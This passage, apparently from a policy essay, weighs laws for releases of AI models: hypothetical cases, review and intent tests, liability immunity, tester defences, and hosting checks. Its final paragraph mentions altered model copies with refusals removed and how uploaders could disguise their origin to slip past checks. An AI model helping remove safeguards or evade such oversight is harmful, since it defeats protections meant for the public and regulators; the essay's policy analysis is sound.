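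Under this law, the company in Release A would have to wait for a review, but nobody there would risk prison for publishing in good faith. The seller in Release B would be committing a crime. The laboratory in Release D would have to pay unless it could show that it took reasonable steps.

The invented upload figures also support using the two tests for different purposes. If the tests make their mistakes independently, officials who review every upload that either test flags would see 48 of the 50 made for misuse and about 507 others, which is tolerable for a review. Requiring both signs for a conviction would leave almost no innocent people among the accused, but the seller in Release B would go free because the model is weak, so intent alone is the better basis for the crime.

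Buytaert likens a layered approach to road law, under which manufacturers certify that cars meet safety standards, drivers pass a test, and many states let a victim sue a bar that served a visibly drunk driver. He once wanted something like the US drug regulator for software, but gave up that idea because the agency approves a drug for particular uses, and a general-purpose AI model has too many uses for that.

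Drafters would still have to decide how much protection developers should get for being careful. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would protect companies that join its scheme from negligence and similar suits when users misuse their models. It favours complete immunity but also considers a rebuttable presumption, which a victim could overcome with evidence, so a careless company could still lose. Immunity would remove the pressure on the most dangerous developers to do more than the scheme requires, and Shavell's argument for joint use depends on that pressure.

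The defence should also depend on what a tester did, because good motives are easy to claim. Latvia published a draft law in July 2026 that would give security researchers express permission to probe certain organisations' systems. *Policy Pulse* (2026) describes it as protecting outcomes instead of intent. A similar defence for testers of AI models could set conditions such as keeping the copies secure and reporting dangerous results.

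Release C shows the combined law's most serious weakness. The hobbyist did not train the original model, may have no provable bad intent and has little money, so none of the law's three parts has much effect. But a company that publishes a similar model has to pay for testing and wait. The law would therefore place the most restrictions on the people who are easiest to find, who may also be the most careful.

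Giving the same duties to everyone who uploads an altered copy of a capable model would close the gap in the law, but thousands of hobbyists could not afford to comply and dishonest uploaders would not try. Legislators could instead require hosting sites to check whether a file comes from a model over the limit and whether the reviewers approved that model with its refusals removed. A large site can afford this check, and hobbyists would not need their own laboratories. But someone who wants to spread a forbidden copy can disguise its origin or share it privately, so the check would stop casual uploaders far more often than determined ones.
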